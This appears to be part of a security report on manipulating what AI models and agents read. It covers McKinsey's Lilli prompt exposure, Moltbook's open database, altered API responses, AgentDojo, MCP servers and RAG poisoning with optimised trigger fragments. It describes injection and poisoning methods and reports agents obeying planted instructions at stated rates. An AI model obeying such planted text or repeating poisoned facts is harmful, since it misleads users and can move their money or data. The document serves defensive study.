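Both attacks exploit the fact that applications store the text that governs a model as ordinary data, which a program can change at any time. Storing prompts in a database lets staff correct them within minutes, without releasing new software. Lilli also had 384,000 assistants, by CodeWall's count, and if each has its own instructions, McKinsey could hardly release new software every time someone creates one. But a change to program code normally goes through review and testing before it reaches users, while a change to a database row can take effect the next time the application loads it. Version control and integrity checks on stored prompts could restore some of that protection.

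In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, considers what could happen if an application also keeps its routing rules, retrieval settings and access permissions as editable rows. An attacker could then change an assistant's answers without writing any text for the model to read. For example, editing a document's metadata might cause the assistant to retrieve an outdated market forecast instead of the current one. A faulty permission might put one employee's history into an answer for another. In both cases the model would be working normally with the wrong material. CodeWall reports finding model configurations and file metadata, but it is not clear how many of Lilli's retrieval settings an attacker could have edited.

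### McKinsey's reply and the missing evidence

The dates up to 9 March come from CodeWall:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The agent finds the SQL injection, and CodeWall documents 27 findings |
| 1 March | CodeWall emails McKinsey's security team |
| 2 March | McKinsey acknowledges the email and asks for detailed evidence. It fixes the unauthenticated endpoints, takes its development environment offline and blocks public access to the API documentation |
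| 9 March | CodeWall publishes its account |
| 11 March | McKinsey publishes a statement |

The Financial Times's source puts the first alert slightly earlier, at the end of February.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the firm fixed the issue within hours of confirming it. McKinsey's investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not confirm or dispute CodeWall's figures.

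Both accounts could be right, even though CodeWall says the exposed messages included discussions of client work. As Kiledjian observes, CodeWall is mostly describing what its agent could reach, while McKinsey is describing the access that investigators found. McKinsey's wording also doesn't rule out access to internal messages that contained no client information.

Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible and the chain of flaws technically sound, but he questions the extent of the attack. CodeWall published no screenshots, no file hashes and none of the exact requests its agent sent, so outsiders can't repeat the attack or check how far it got. He also thinks the account has too little technical detail to support the claim of full read and write access within two hours, because extracting data through blind SQL injection is usually slow. D'Angelo likewise concludes that the public record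 supports the general account of the incident but does not prove every step or row count.

Price says McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. This would support CodeWall's account, since McKinsey would have had a chance to object to the figures, but we have only Price's word for it. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the break-in as having "reportedly" happened, and the only report it lists is CodeWall's own post.

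CodeWall also had a commercial interest in a dramatic result. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as a calling card for the company, which later published similar reports about McKinsey's rivals BCG and Bain. In CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent again used SQL injection, through an account that could read and write to 11 databases. CodeWall says the agent could read Bain's system prompt but doesn't claim it could change it.

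CodeWall also says that rewriting a prompt in Lilli "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company that logs changes to its database or keeps earlier versions of its configuration might detect the rewrite. McKinsey has not published details of its logging, and its statement covers access to client data but not changes to prompts. The public therefore does not know whether the investigators checked the prompts for changes or had the records to do so.

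## Moltbook: a public database key that let anyone edit what agents read

CodeWall reported that it could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but not that it tried. A month earlier, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had changed a live post on Moltbook, a forum whose readers are AI agents. They needed only a key that the site sent to every visitor's browser, not an account or SQL injection.

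Moltbook launched on 28 January 2026 and looks much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. They mostly use an API, while humans largely watch, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and that can run commands and send emails. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, has said he wrote none of the code and had an AI build the site, a practice known as vibe coding. Meta confirmed in March that it had bought Moltbook, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

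### How posts reach an agent

To join, an agent installs a "skill", a set of files with instructions for using Moltbook's API. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an agent following these files checks in every 30 minutes by default, a routine called a heartbeat. It downloads another file of instructions from the site and then requests posts, including the 15 newest in its own feed and the 10 at the top of the "hot" feed. The text of these posts goes into the agent's context.

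Moltbook retrieves posts by age or popularity, without a vector store or the need for a user's query. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess what people will ask, but the post has to be in a feed when agents check in. When Zenity Labs studied the site some weeks after its launch, cryptocurrency spam was pushing ordinary posts out of the newest 15 in less than a minute. Some posts at the top of the hot feed, however, had been there for more than 17 days, and agents kept fetching them.

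### Row-level security

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and generates an API for each one. Code in a visitor's browser can query the database directly through this API, but it must send a key, which anyone can read in the page's code. Supabase therefore issues a "publishable" key, which identifies the project and is not meant to be secret. According to Supabase's *Securing your data*, this key is safe to expose if the developer has turned on row-level security, the database rules that control which rows each caller may read or change.

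The database makes two checks on each request, as Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains. Grants determine whether a type of caller, such as a visitor who has not logged in, may perform an operation on a table. Policies then determine which rows the operation applies to, much like a condition that the database adds to every query. If the policy on a table of private messages requires the caller to be the recipient, a user who requests the whole table gets only the messages sent to them, and a visitor with only the publishable key gets an empty list.

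The publishable key gives access to no rows when row-level security is on and no policies have been written. When row-level security is off, only the table's grants limit what the key can do. Until recently, Supabase's default settings granted visitors permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table, according to Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically*. With those grants, the key gives full access to the table. Supabase's automated checker flags this configuration as an error, and Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* calls it "critically unsafe".

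A forum could safely let everyone read its posts if its developer gave the publishable key permission to read the posts table but not to change it. The site's server would write new posts using a secret key, which must never reach a browser because it bypasses row-level security.

Supabase scheduled the change for 30 May 2026, when new projects would stop making the broad grants by default. It had already described a move towards safer defaults in its *Security Retro: 2025* (Supabase, 2026), three weeks before Moltbook launched, so the change may not have been a response to Moltbook, despite its timing.

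### Reading closed first, writing later

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says that within minutes of browsing the site, Wiz researchers found the publishable key in a JavaScript file that every visitor's browser loads. They used it to request a few agents' names and authentication tokens. The database returned the tokens, although row-level security should have produced an empty list or an error. The database's error messages also suggested the names of other tables, which helped the researchers map about 4.75 million exposed records. These included 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained agents' OpenAI keys.

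Wiz then worked with Moltbook's team through several rounds of repairs:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the table of agents, with their tokens |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | It secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still change any post |
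| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks writing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more exposed tables, one with 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

The first two repairs mainly protected tables of private data. Posts are public, so a team looking for leaked secrets would have little reason to worry about the table that held them. After the first repair, strangers could no longer read the agents' tokens, but for at least an hour they could still edit the posts that agents read.

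To confirm the flaw, the researchers replaced the title and text of an existing post with a short notice saying the edit was a disclosure test. They could not restore the original once Moltbook had blocked write access. Moltbook's team deleted the notice a few hours later.

Nobody has published an account of how long the table was open or whether anyone else used it. Wiz says the flaw casts doubt on every post, vote and karma score (a measure of an agent's reputation) from that period. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the misconfiguration independently. If two people found it within four days of the launch, others may have too.

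### Editing a post or borrowing an agent's name

An attacker could use the database to put text in front of agents in two ways. One was to edit a post directly, as Wiz did. Wiz's request changed only the title and text, so the post would presumably have kept its author's name, its votes and its place in the feed. An attacker could have chosen a popular post by a well-known agent and altered a single paragraph.

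An attacker could also copy an agent's token and use it with Moltbook's ordinary API. The site would treat the attacker as that agent and accept new posts, comments and private messages in its name. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder whose interest had helped make the site famous. An attacker could have posted cryptocurrency promotions or false statements about AI safety as Karpathy's agent.

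The two routes need different repairs. Row-level security stops direct edits, but an already copied token keeps working until the site cancels it. An ownership check would not help, as with the derived keys in RAGFlow. O'Reilly doubted that Moltbook would replace the tokens. He pointed out in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* that doing so would lock out every agent, and that the site might have no way to send out new ones. TechRadar later reported that Moltbook went offline and reset all the tokens, but it gives no date, so it is unclear how long a copied token would have remained useful.

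O'Reilly also described a subtler attack, in which someone with a stolen token posts an instruction as the agent and waits for the agent to find it in its own history. He said this could work because agents read and trust their own earlier posts. He presented it as a possibility and described no test, and Wiz did not report posting with a stolen token. Directly editing one of the agent's old posts should have the same effect.

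### No report of an agent obeying the edited text

Wiz demonstrated the first of the four stages, writing, on a live system, which neither the Open WebUI advisories nor CodeWall's report did. Agents probably retrieved the altered post, since it was on the site for several hours while they were fetching posts, but Wiz did not report checking whether any agent received it. The notice contained no instructions for an agent to follow. Wiz lists prompt injection among the things an attacker could have done, but does not claim to have seen an agent follow text planted this way.

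In the press, Roytburg (2026) went further, writing in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that potentially millions of agents could have picked up and acted on planted instructions. That is an inference, and the number is doubtful because many of the 1.5 million registered agents may never have read a post. They belonged to about 17,000 people, and Wiz found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script.

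### The count of 506 injection attempts

Accounts of the database flaw often also mention 506 prompt injection attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, cites the figure as a sign that the risk "isn't hypothetical". It comes from Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), which the Norwegian researchers Riegler and Gautam published on 31 January. They collected 19,802 posts, a little under half of those on the site, and counted 506 (2.6%) with embedded instructions aimed at agents. They don't explain how they identified these posts, so it is hard to judge how many were false alarms or how many others they missed.

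The figure counts attempts, and the report does not measure what agents did after reading the posts. Although the abstract calls the techniques "effective", Riegler and Gautam write only that an agent that processed such a post without filtering it could end up voting, following accounts or making other API calls.

Tran writes that a single malicious actor was responsible for most of the injection activity, which also differs slightly from what Riegler and Gautam report. They attribute 61% of "API injection attempts" to one account, but that is 17 of 28 comments, which they counted separately from the 506 posts. The account they name as the main source of the posts wrote 60 of them, or about 12%.

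There is also no sign that these posts depended on the open database. Anyone with an agent could publish one normally. The security company Permiso found agents whose operators had told them to inject instructions into other agents, for instance to make those agents delete their own accounts. Permiso says in SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* that these operators were not attacking the site's infrastructure. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likewise describes people who bypassed the site's checks that posters were agents and ran injection campaigns by posting.

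### What permitted posts achieved

The best evidence that Moltbook's agents act on what they read comes from a campaign that did not rely on a security flaw. Zenity Labs published posts linking to a harmless page and recorded who visited it. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries.

Zenity Labs first tested its wording in a laboratory. It saved a copy of the site's list of new posts, replaced one post with its own, and had agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models read the copy. The agents largely ignored posts built on simple injection patterns and skipped or voted down posts that seemed like spam. Posts written as a story or an investigation did much better, especially if they discussed agents' own settings. These results seem to conflict with Gautam's remark, in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents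 interact at scale*, that agents are naive and "do what they are told". The posts from the account with 60 repeated a plain request for votes and follows almost word for word, so they may have achieved very little.

The campaign covers writing posts, getting agents to retrieve them, and a mild form of obedience, which is opening a link. It gives no attack success rate because Zenity Labs could not tell how many agents read the posts and did nothing. Internet addresses also give only a rough count of agents. An owner might be happy for an agent to open an interesting link, but sending out the owner's files is a much larger step, and Zenity Labs did not test it on the live site.

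Ordinary posting also had limits that someone with write access to the database could have avoided. A new account could publish only once every two hours, and the site suspended accounts that repeated themselves. Zenity Labs had to run several accounts, vary each post and add its own votes. It estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 votes in under a minute to reach the top ten of the hot feed. On 31 January, anyone with the publishable key could instead have edited a post that was already there. The highest-scoring post in Riegler and Gautam's sample had 315,446 upvotes.

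## Third-party APIs: experiments with altered responses

In the cases so far, the flaw was in the application or site that held the text. Many applications also fetch text from other companies' services, such as weather or news APIs. An attacker who controls or has broken into one of these services can change what a model reads without touching the application. The application's operator can't repair the flaw because it is in someone else's software.

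### From the outside service to the context

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is cold in London. The application sends the model's request to a weather service along with an API key, and copies the JSON response into the model's context. The user sees only the sentence the model writes from that response.

Two security measures protect this exchange, but neither checks whether the data is accurate. The encrypted connection uses a certificate to show the application that it has reached the real owner of the domain name, and it stops anyone from altering the response on the way. The API key tells the service which customer is calling. If an intruder has changed the temperatures in the provider's database, the provider's genuine server will still send the false figures over an encrypted connection in reply to a request with a valid key.

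In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish a provider that deliberately returns crafted responses from an honest service that an attacker has taken over. They treat tool output as untrusted in both cases. An honest service can also pass on hostile text without being compromised. For example, a news API distributes articles that other people wrote.

Keeping the API key away from the model doesn't solve this problem either. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a product of their own company, Corvic AI, that adds the key to each request outside the model's view. All 16 of their checks had the expected security outcome. But they judged, without measuring it, that the product lowers the risk from indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12 on a 25-point scale. They did not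 test a compromised service, in which case the product would send the key to the correct address and the hostile response would come back as usual.

### False weather, dates and names

An early experiment with altered responses comes from Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*. They connected GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Gemini to a weather service, Wikipedia's API and a news service, and asked questions from two public collections. Before the model read a response, they altered it in one of three ways:

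- **Deletion** removed a fact, such as the location in a weather report or a date in an encyclopedia article.
- **Insertion** added misleading words, for instance "not" before a location, or an extra name after a person's name in a news story.
- **Substitution** replaced the fact with a false one. Every location in the weather reports became Sydney, and every year in the encyclopedia articles became 1937.

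An insertion succeeded if the added material appeared in the answer and the model did not recognise it as out of place. A deletion succeeded if the model neither noticed the missing fact nor compensated for it. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of "valid instances". Zhao and colleagues do not define that term or report how many questions they asked.

For substitution, they measured how often the true fact disappeared and how often the false one appeared, then took the harmonic mean of the two rates. When they replaced names in news stories, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo left out the original name in 95.3% of cases and gave the false one in 75.8%, for a combined score of 84.4%, which is not a share of attempts. The last column of this table, the rate at which the false fact appeared, better indicates whether an attacker could make a model repeat a chosen falsehood.

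| API and altered facts | Model | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution (combined) | False fact appeared after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: location and temperature | GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.4% | 64.5% | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| | Gemini | 90.3% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Encyclopedia: dates | GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.6% | 30.1% | 73.6% | 63.3% |
| | Gemini | 55.8% | 33.7% | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| News: people, organisations, places | GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.0% | 11.8% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
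| | Gemini | 80.7% | 8.2% | 70.0% | 57.8% |

Insertion worked least well, especially in news stories, where the true name was still present and the model could leave out the addition. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that substitution generally worked better than deletion on the weather service, but in their figures it did so in only two of six comparisons.

The models were better at resisting an altered fact when it contradicted what they had learned in training. In one failed attack, the researchers changed the typical age for a midlife crisis from between 40 and 60 to between 1 and 60, and the model still answered 40 to 60. Training data can't include today's temperature in London, so a newer model would presumably also repeat a plausible false figure.

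The altered responses contain no instructions, so none of these attacks is a prompt injection. Insertion and substitution are knowledge poisoning, and deletion adds no text. The experiment starts after the attacker has written the text and got it retrieved, and it measures only whether the model repeats the altered response as true.

### AgentDojo: instructions in tool results

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a tool's result contains an instruction. The benchmark has four simulated environments, in which an agent performs a user's task by calling tools. Each environment has its own user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The benchmark tests every user task with every injection task from the same environment.

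| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Obtain a security code from the user's inbox |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible |
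| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

Later versions have 949 pairs. According to *SecOPD* (2026), 560 of these are in the workspace environment, which accounts for the entire increase.

A test runs as follows:

1. The benchmark fills the environment with invented emails, transactions or hotel reviews.
2. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it. The benchmark uses this list to find places in the tools' output that the agent will read.
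3. It inserts the attacker's text there, for example in the body of an email.
4. The agent carries out the user's request, calling tools as it chooses.
5. Ordinary program code inspects the environment afterwards to see whether, for instance, money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because the planted instruction might influence it too.

The main attack poses as an important message from the user and asks the model to complete the attacker's task before the original one. Its success depends heavily on wording. Three other versions, including two from earlier research, succeeded against GPT-4o in only 4% to 6% of cases. Using the wrong name for the user cut the main attack's success rate from 46% to 23%. A service that already has the customer's name could avoid that mistake.

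AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task despite the planted text and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal. This rate can be low even when an attack makes the agent much less useful, because the agent may neither obey the attacker nor finish the user's task.

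Of the four stages, the benchmark assumes that the attacker has written the text and nearly guarantees that the agent retrieves it. It then measures obedience and a simulated effect together. Most of the planted text represents something a stranger contributed to an honest service, such as a web page, but a malicious API's response would enter the context in the same way. A malicious API could also control the whole response, which might make the attack stronger. GPT-4o obeyed in 92% of the Slack cases, and Debenedetti and colleagues think this may be because the attacker controls so much of the tools' output there.

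These were some of the original results, with no added defence:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked. Command R+ completed only a quarter of its users' tasks, so its 1% attack success rate is little evidence of resistance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark can give the agent an injection task as an ordinary request, which helps separate inability from resistance.

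### Results from 2026

Researchers who test defences on AgentDojo usually also run the undefended model, and these baselines show how newer models behave. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo's important-message attack in the banking, Slack and travel environments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) used the same attack on 20 banking pairs for each of two models. *Kairos* (2026) covers all four environments, and *GRAD* (2026) reports 70 runs across them.

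| Source | Undefended model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Three environments | 50.4% |
| *Kairos* | GPT-4.1 | Four environments | 47.0% |
| *Kairos* | Qwen3.6-35B | Four environments | 28.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Three environments | 22.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Three environments | 6.9% |
| *GRAD* | DeepSeek Flash | 70 runs | 1.4% |
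| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Three environments | 0.3% |
| *aiAuthZ* | Gemini 3 Flash | 20 banking pairs | 0% |
| *aiAuthZ* | Fable 5 | 20 banking pairs | 0% |

Several of the totals for Ma and colleagues are sums of their results for separate groups of tasks. The rows are not directly comparable. The *Kairos* averages give each environment equal weight, so Slack raises them despite having the fewest pairs, because GPT-4.1 followed the planted instructions there in 88.6% of cases. The two DeepSeek results also differ widely. In the *GRAD* runs, the planted text reached the model all 70 times and the model followed it once, so failed delivery can't explain the low score, but the choice of tasks, the settings or the model version might.

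Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash both completed every user task when there was no attack, so a general inability to do the tasks doesn't explain why no attacks succeeded against them. But zero successes in 20 attempts is weak evidence of resistance. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks when the planted text was present, so an attacker who only wanted to stop people paying their bills would have succeeded every time. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a related problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attacks succeeded under the default system prompt, but the model often put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. The researchers told it to act without asking for clarification so that they could distinguish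 resistance to the attack from inaction.

Testing only a fixed attack can also understate the risk, because an attacker who sees it fail can try different wording. Ma and colleagues had another model rewrite the planted text over six rounds, using only information about which attempts had worked. Rewriting made little difference against undefended models where the original attack was weak. The success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 6.9% to 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini. Rewriting matters more against some added defences, which a later section covers.

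The user's request had a larger effect. With the original attack, GPT-4o-mini obeyed the planted text in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything the agent had to do, and in 87.5% when the user told the agent to follow whatever a file or web page said, though there were only 24 cases of the second kind. Those requests require the agent to take instructions from outside text, where the attacker's instructions look much like the ones the user meant.

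*AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mainly use a benchmark now public as IPI Arena, rather than AgentDojo, in their own reports.

### Responses from Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools, and it makes it easy to add outside services. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) describes its parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host manages the connection to a server. The server is a separate program that offers tools or data, and anyone may have written it.

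*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) divides an interaction into three phases. First, the user registers the server, and the host collects the names and descriptions of its tools. The model then calls a tool with parameters of specified types. Finally, the server runs the tool, often reading from other outside sources, and returns a free-form result. That result can contain an instruction inserted by a malicious server or passed on by an honest one from a page it has read.

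A server can also change after the user has approved it. *MCP-DPT* (2026) reports that hosts often relaunch every registered server at startup without asking again. A server could return accurate results for months, then begin adding instructions to them after its owner sold or lost control of it. Servers can also inject prompts through MCP's sampling feature, which lets them send the client a prompt for the model to complete.

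AgentDojo's scores are only a rough guide to how often a model would follow instructions from a malicious MCP server. The benchmark's tools are Python functions, but their results enter the context in much the same way as an MCP server's. The scores don't account for what a host adds, such as a request for the user's approval before a payment.

### What schema validation catches

A common precaution is to check each response against a schema, which lists the fields that a response should contain and the type of each one. The weather response that Zhao and colleagues reproduce has a numerical temperature, 11, and a short text description of the conditions, "Partly cloudy". A basic schema would require the temperature to be a number, and the location and description to be text. This is how it would deal with six altered versions of the response:

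| Alteration | Basic schema | Further check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is the word "warm" | Rejects it | |
| The temperature is missing | Rejects it, if the field is compulsory | |
| The temperature is 500 | Accepts it | A range of possible values |
| The temperature is 31 instead of 11 | Accepts it | Comparison with another weather service |
| The location is Sydney, but the user asked about London | Accepts it | Comparison with the request |
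| The description tells the model to forward the user's emails | Accepts it | A list of permitted descriptions |

The schema accepts the last version because an instruction is valid text. Developers can prevent this fairly easily when the data is about weather. A weather service needs only a limited set of descriptions, so the application can reject any that isn't on its list, or leave the field out and give the model only the temperature. An attacker could still falsify the temperature, but couldn't put an instruction in a numeric field.

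The same approach would have stopped some of the 2024 attacks on the weather service. An application that required each response to give the requested location would have rejected responses that left the location out or changed it to Sydney.

It would not have worked for the encyclopedia or the news service, whose responses put a whole passage into a single text field. An article with a date removed, a name changed or an instruction added is still text. Developers can't list every permitted article in advance, and a length limit would still allow a one-sentence instruction. The free-form result of an MCP tool has the same problem, unless the server's developer splits it into fields narrow enough to check.

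## The retrieval experiments: whether planted text is found

AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where the agent is almost certain to read it. An attacker who writes to a knowledge base can't be sure the text will be retrieved, and several research groups have tested how hard it is to get a planted chunk into the top k results.

### How a chunk reaches the top k

We can picture an embedding's list of numbers as an arrow. Vector stores commonly compare a question q with a chunk c by the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

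sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For q = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0.8, 0.6), both lengths are 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

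If sₖ is the similarity of the k-th most similar clean chunk, a planted chunk p gets into the context when

sim(q, p) > sₖ

and the clean chunk in k-th place drops out. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and k is 3. These similarities are invented:

| Clean chunk | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Refund policy | 0.84 |
| Returns FAQ | 0.79 |
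| Exchange guide | 0.74 |
| Gift card terms | 0.66 |

To reach the model, a planted note needs a higher similarity than the exchange guide, which ranks third at 0.74. A note with a similarity of 0.70 ranks fourth, so the model never receives it. If the attacker rewords the note and raises its similarity to 0.78, it replaces the exchange guide in third place. The model still receives the refund policy and the FAQ, which both give the correct period of thirty days.

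### PoisonedRAG: false answers to chosen questions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could make a RAG application give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add texts to the knowledge base but can't read it or query the language model.

Each planted text has to rank among the top k for the question (the retrieval condition) and make a model that reads it give the false answer (the generation condition). A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question alone, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the false answer in only 2% to 6% of cases.

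They therefore created a separate part for each condition and joined the two. A language model wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and they checked that a model reading it would give that answer. They put the question in front of the passage to get it retrieved. They also tried a version for attackers who have a copy of the embedding model and can tune the opening words, but it was only slightly better at retrieval.

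They used 100 questions from each of three public collections, planted five texts per question and set k to 5. The last column shows the results when they planted only the false passages, without the question.

| Collection | Clean texts | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Success, PaLM 2 | Success, GPT-4 | Success without the question, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 97% | 69% |
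| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 92% | 57% |

The attack counted as successful if the model's response contained the false answer as a string of text. By this measure it succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-4 on the Natural Questions dataset, but when the researchers read the responses themselves, they counted 92%. The attack also worked on 21 million Wikipedia passages, with success rates of 94% to 100%. Success rates were lower, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

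Five planted texts among millions took up nearly the whole context because k, the number of passages retrieved, was also 5. The model seldom had a correct passage to compare them with. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when they raised k above the number of planted texts, because clean passages filled the extra places.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with one planted text per question. On the Natural Questions, the search still returned the planted text 99% of the time, but Llama 2 7B gave the false answer in only 58% of cases, compared with 97% in the original experiment with five texts. The false-answer rates for the other two collections were 61% and 64%. The rates most likely fell because the context now also included four clean passages. Some defences use such disagreement between passages by comparing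 the answers they support.

Later attacks try to make a single planted text more effective. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. *ToxicRAG* (2026) words the planted document as an update to existing knowledge, so that the model will favor it over the older passages retrieved with it.

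PoisonedRAG, a knowledge-poisoning attack, plants false passages that contain no instructions. For comparison, Zou and colleagues also planted texts that told the model which answer to give. These succeeded in 62% of cases on Natural Questions and 71% on MS MARCO, well below the rates for the false passages, partly because the search returned the instructions less often.

### Tests that assumed retrieval

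An instruction to forward emails or run a program has little in common with a question about refunds, so a retriever is less likely to return it than a false statement about refunds. Chang and colleagues argue that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection avoided this problem. Some put the hostile text in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Others used a collection that contained only one malicious text, or required the user's question to include special words.

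The experiments measured how often a search would return planted text, using 11 public collections for testing search engines. The collections cover subjects including medicine, finance and fact-checking, and the largest holds 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, one text was planted that told the model to give a fixed answer. When nothing was done to raise its ranking, this text never reached the top five results in any collection.

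They then split the planted text into two parts. The attack fragment carries the instruction. The trigger fragment is a short string in front of it that serves only to raise the text's similarity to a chosen question. A program finds the trigger by trying many strings and concentrating on those that score best. It has no access to the collection, but it can send text to the embedding model and get the numbers back. The search takes up to 150,000 requests per question, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's model and $0.76 with the most expensive model they tried.

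With a trigger of three tokens, the planted text reached the top five results for 28.4% of questions on average. Five tokens raised this to 63.0%, and ten tokens to 94.1%. The abstract's claim of "near-100% retrieval" across the 11 collections is true of eight of them. With ten tokens, the rates on the other three were 87.6%, 77.5% and, for MS MARCO, 74.0%.

### Why some collections resist

These differences depended on how closely the clean documents matched the question. Chang and colleagues call this corpus competition and measure it by sₖ, the similarity of the k-th clean document to the question. In a medical collection where the attack always worked, sₖ averaged about 0.64. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Collection size did not explain the differences. The trigger worked for 99.8% of questions on a collection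 of 5.4 million documents but only 77.5% on one with fewer than 100,000.

A company's knowledge base would presumably vary in the same way from topic to topic. If it has a dozen good articles about refunds, a planted text on refunds has to outrank most of them. An attacker would do better to pick a question that people ask but nobody has written about.

Chang and colleagues say that putting the question in front of the planted text, as Zou and colleagues did, barely helps. On one collection, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. But in their other tests, it succeeded for 97% to 100% of questions when the planted text was a false passage, which is already about the subject of the question. It also usually worked for instructions hidden in emails.

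The trigger depends on the embedding model. On a collection of financial questions, Chang and colleagues report near-perfect retrieval with all eight models they tested, and larger or newer models were no safer. However, a trigger built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Triggers built with OpenAI's model worked better on other models, averaging 74%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the application uses would have to guess.

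A trigger's position can also matter. With OpenAI's model, a trigger built for the start of a text worked 80% of the time there but almost never after the researchers moved it to position 20. Most other models were much less sensitive to position. An application that adds a title to each chunk, or cuts the document at a different point, could therefore disable some triggers by accident. *Confundo* (2026) reports that realistic document processing can greatly weaken earlier poisoning texts, and *DisarmRAG* (2025) finds that earlier attacks fail under realistic configurations.

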